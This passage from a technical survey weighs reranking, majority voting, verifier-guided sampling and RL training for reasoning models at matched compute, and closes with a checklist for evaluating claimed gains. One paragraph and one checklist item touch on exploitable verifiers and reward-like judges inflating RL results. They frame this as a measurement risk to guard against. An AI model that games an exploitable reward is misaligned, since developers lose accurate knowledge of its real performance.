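If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that the fifth attempt is the first to succeed is 0.08 for p = 0.2, 0.01 for p = 0.01 and 0.0001 for p = 0.9. Extra samples therefore help most on problems of medium difficulty. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used stored samples to test the opposite rule, which gives harder problems more attempts. The best published version of that rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over equal allocation when the model solved most problems, but at most 13% on hard sets, even with the true success rates.

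A developer rarely knows those rates. Bae estimated them from a related model's past results on the same problems and used a final-answer check to drop solved problems. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%. Without those past results, no policy beat giving every unsolved problem another attempt in turn. The gain also nearly disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers. This allocation therefore suits repeated test suites and RL training sets better than new questions from users.

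When choosing one configuration for a whole workload, Iyengar's pilot-based method came within 0.62 points of the best choice under all five ways of penalizing each sample to represent compute, money and delay.

### When the final check is expensive

Some sound checks, such as a large test suite or an expert's review, take far more time or compute than generating a sample. A verifier that needs little compute can then decide which candidates are worth checking. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) prove that when the probabilities are known, the best policy is to check a candidate only if its chance of passing exceeds a fixed threshold.

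Suppose generating and scoring a sample costs $1 and a final check costs $10. One sample in ten gets a high score, and half of those pass the check, compared with 1% of the rest. Checking only the high scorers costs an average of $2 per sample generated and finds a correct answer in 5% of samples, so each correct answer costs $40. Checking every sample would raise that to about $186.

In practice these probabilities are unknown and differ between problems. The researchers' method, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it draws more samples and checks the highest-scoring unchecked ones until one passes. To solve every problem, as ADAP did, a policy with fixed numbers of samples and checks needed at least 2.9 times ADAP's budget on math and 5.5 times on code. With the same average budget as ADAP, the best fixed policy succeeded on 74% of math trials and 88% of coding trials.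 The tests included only problems with at least one correct solution among the stored samples, so a real system would also need a rule for when to give up.

### Few comparisons match total compute

Few studies compare RL and reranking on reasoning problems at equal total compute, including training. One difficulty is that the number of samples per question that equalizes compute depends on the number of questions. With the illustrative compute figures, the reranker gets 220 samples per question if the training is spread over 10,000 questions, but only 4 if it is spread over a million.

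Most comparisons count only the compute used to answer questions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares base models with their RL versions on MATH-500 under majority voting, and reports the tokens used. It also tests base models that start each answer with a well-chosen opening. Majority voting without the opening needed 3.6 to 12 times as many tokens to match a single answer with it. With the opening and the same number of samples, two of the four base models matched their RL versions from two samples on, one did better and one did worse. A better prompt adds almost no compute, so both sides of a comparison should have one.

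The original model should also be allowed to reason for longer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that on math, a larger budget for the first attempt used compute more efficiently than a second call to verify or revise the answer. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) points out that a result at one budget may not hold at another.

### First choices for six situations

**With few hard questions and ample time**, reranking is the first method to try, or search if a sound check exists. For 500 questions, even 256 samples each would take the equivalent of about 141,000 samples in the example, 6% of what training takes. If a pilot shows that the model almost never finds a correct answer, a stronger model is a better choice.

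**For many easy questions under a latency limit**, the better choice is to train the model to answer once, starting with a round of fine-tuning on its own best samples. In the example, this would save 65 times the training cost over ten million questions. The choice is wrong if the trained model's slowest answers exceed the limit, or if the original model's single answers are already about as accurate as its reranked ones.

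Without access to the model's weights, a team can use majority voting where answers can be compared, and then test whether a verifier improves on it. This test needs little compute, because *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a single round of verification predicts the gain from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. If the number of questions is far above the break-even point, training an open-weight model may be cheaper.

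If a verifier cannot run at deployment, for example because it needs a reference answer, the developer can still use it during training, either for RL or to select samples for fine-tuning. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, RL avoids failing responses but may drop some kinds of solution, so fine-tuning is the safer start if the system will later need varied samples. The developer may not need to train the generator at all if a second verifier, trained on the first one's labels, reranks well.

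If the verifier is known to be exploitable, reranking with a small n is preferable to RL because it is easier to undo. It still has to beat majority voting, or random choice where voting is impossible. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that their smallest code verifier did worse than random choice in some best-of-n tests. RL becomes reasonable if, in a short run, performance measured against independent labels keeps improving along with the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training tolerates many verifier errors, but the stronger judges it uses may share some of the verifiers' biases.

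If a strong SFT model's pass@k is barely above its pass@1, neither method is a good first choice. Reranking would have almost nothing to select, and most RL groups would be all right or all wrong. New solutions from a stronger teacher, or an earlier SFT checkpoint with more varied samples, are more promising. If pass@k rises clearly at a higher temperature or on harder problems, both methods are worth testing.

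### A checklist for a claimed gain

1. **Same samples.** Both models should get the same number of samples and the same token limit, and each should have a suitable prompt.
2. **Same verifier, independent judge.** Both methods should use the same verifier, and something unrelated to it should grade the results. In Bhatnagar's study, people put RL 5.5 points ahead of best-of-16. A judge resembling the RL reward put the lead at 10.8 points, and one resembling the reranker's selector put best-of-16 ahead by 0.5.
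3. **Same compute.** The count should include scoring, critiques and discarded samples, and it should state how many questions share the training cost. Epochs are a poor substitute. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), by Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, RL reached its plateau in half as many epochs as SFT, but it also had to generate and check three plans per problem.
4. **Majority voting.** Any method that uses extra tokens should beat a vote that uses the same number. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made 36 such comparisons on math. No method was reliably better than voting, and ten were reliably worse. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model picked the best of its own eight samples, it did 8 to 11 points worse than a vote over the same samples. At 7 billion parameters the gap was 1 to 2 points.
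5. **Error bars.** With 150 questions, Mirzaei's standard errors for the difference between two methods ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, so even a 6-point gain could be noise. Those figures compare the methods question by question. Treating the two sets of results as independent makes the errors about 1.4 times larger.
6. **An untouched test set.** The developers should choose the checkpoint, n and prompt on other problems. If the claim is about reasoning in general, the test also needs unfamiliar kinds of problem. Belcamino and colleagues' fine-tuned model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in familiar domains and for none in two unfamiliar ones, and adding RL did not change the second result.
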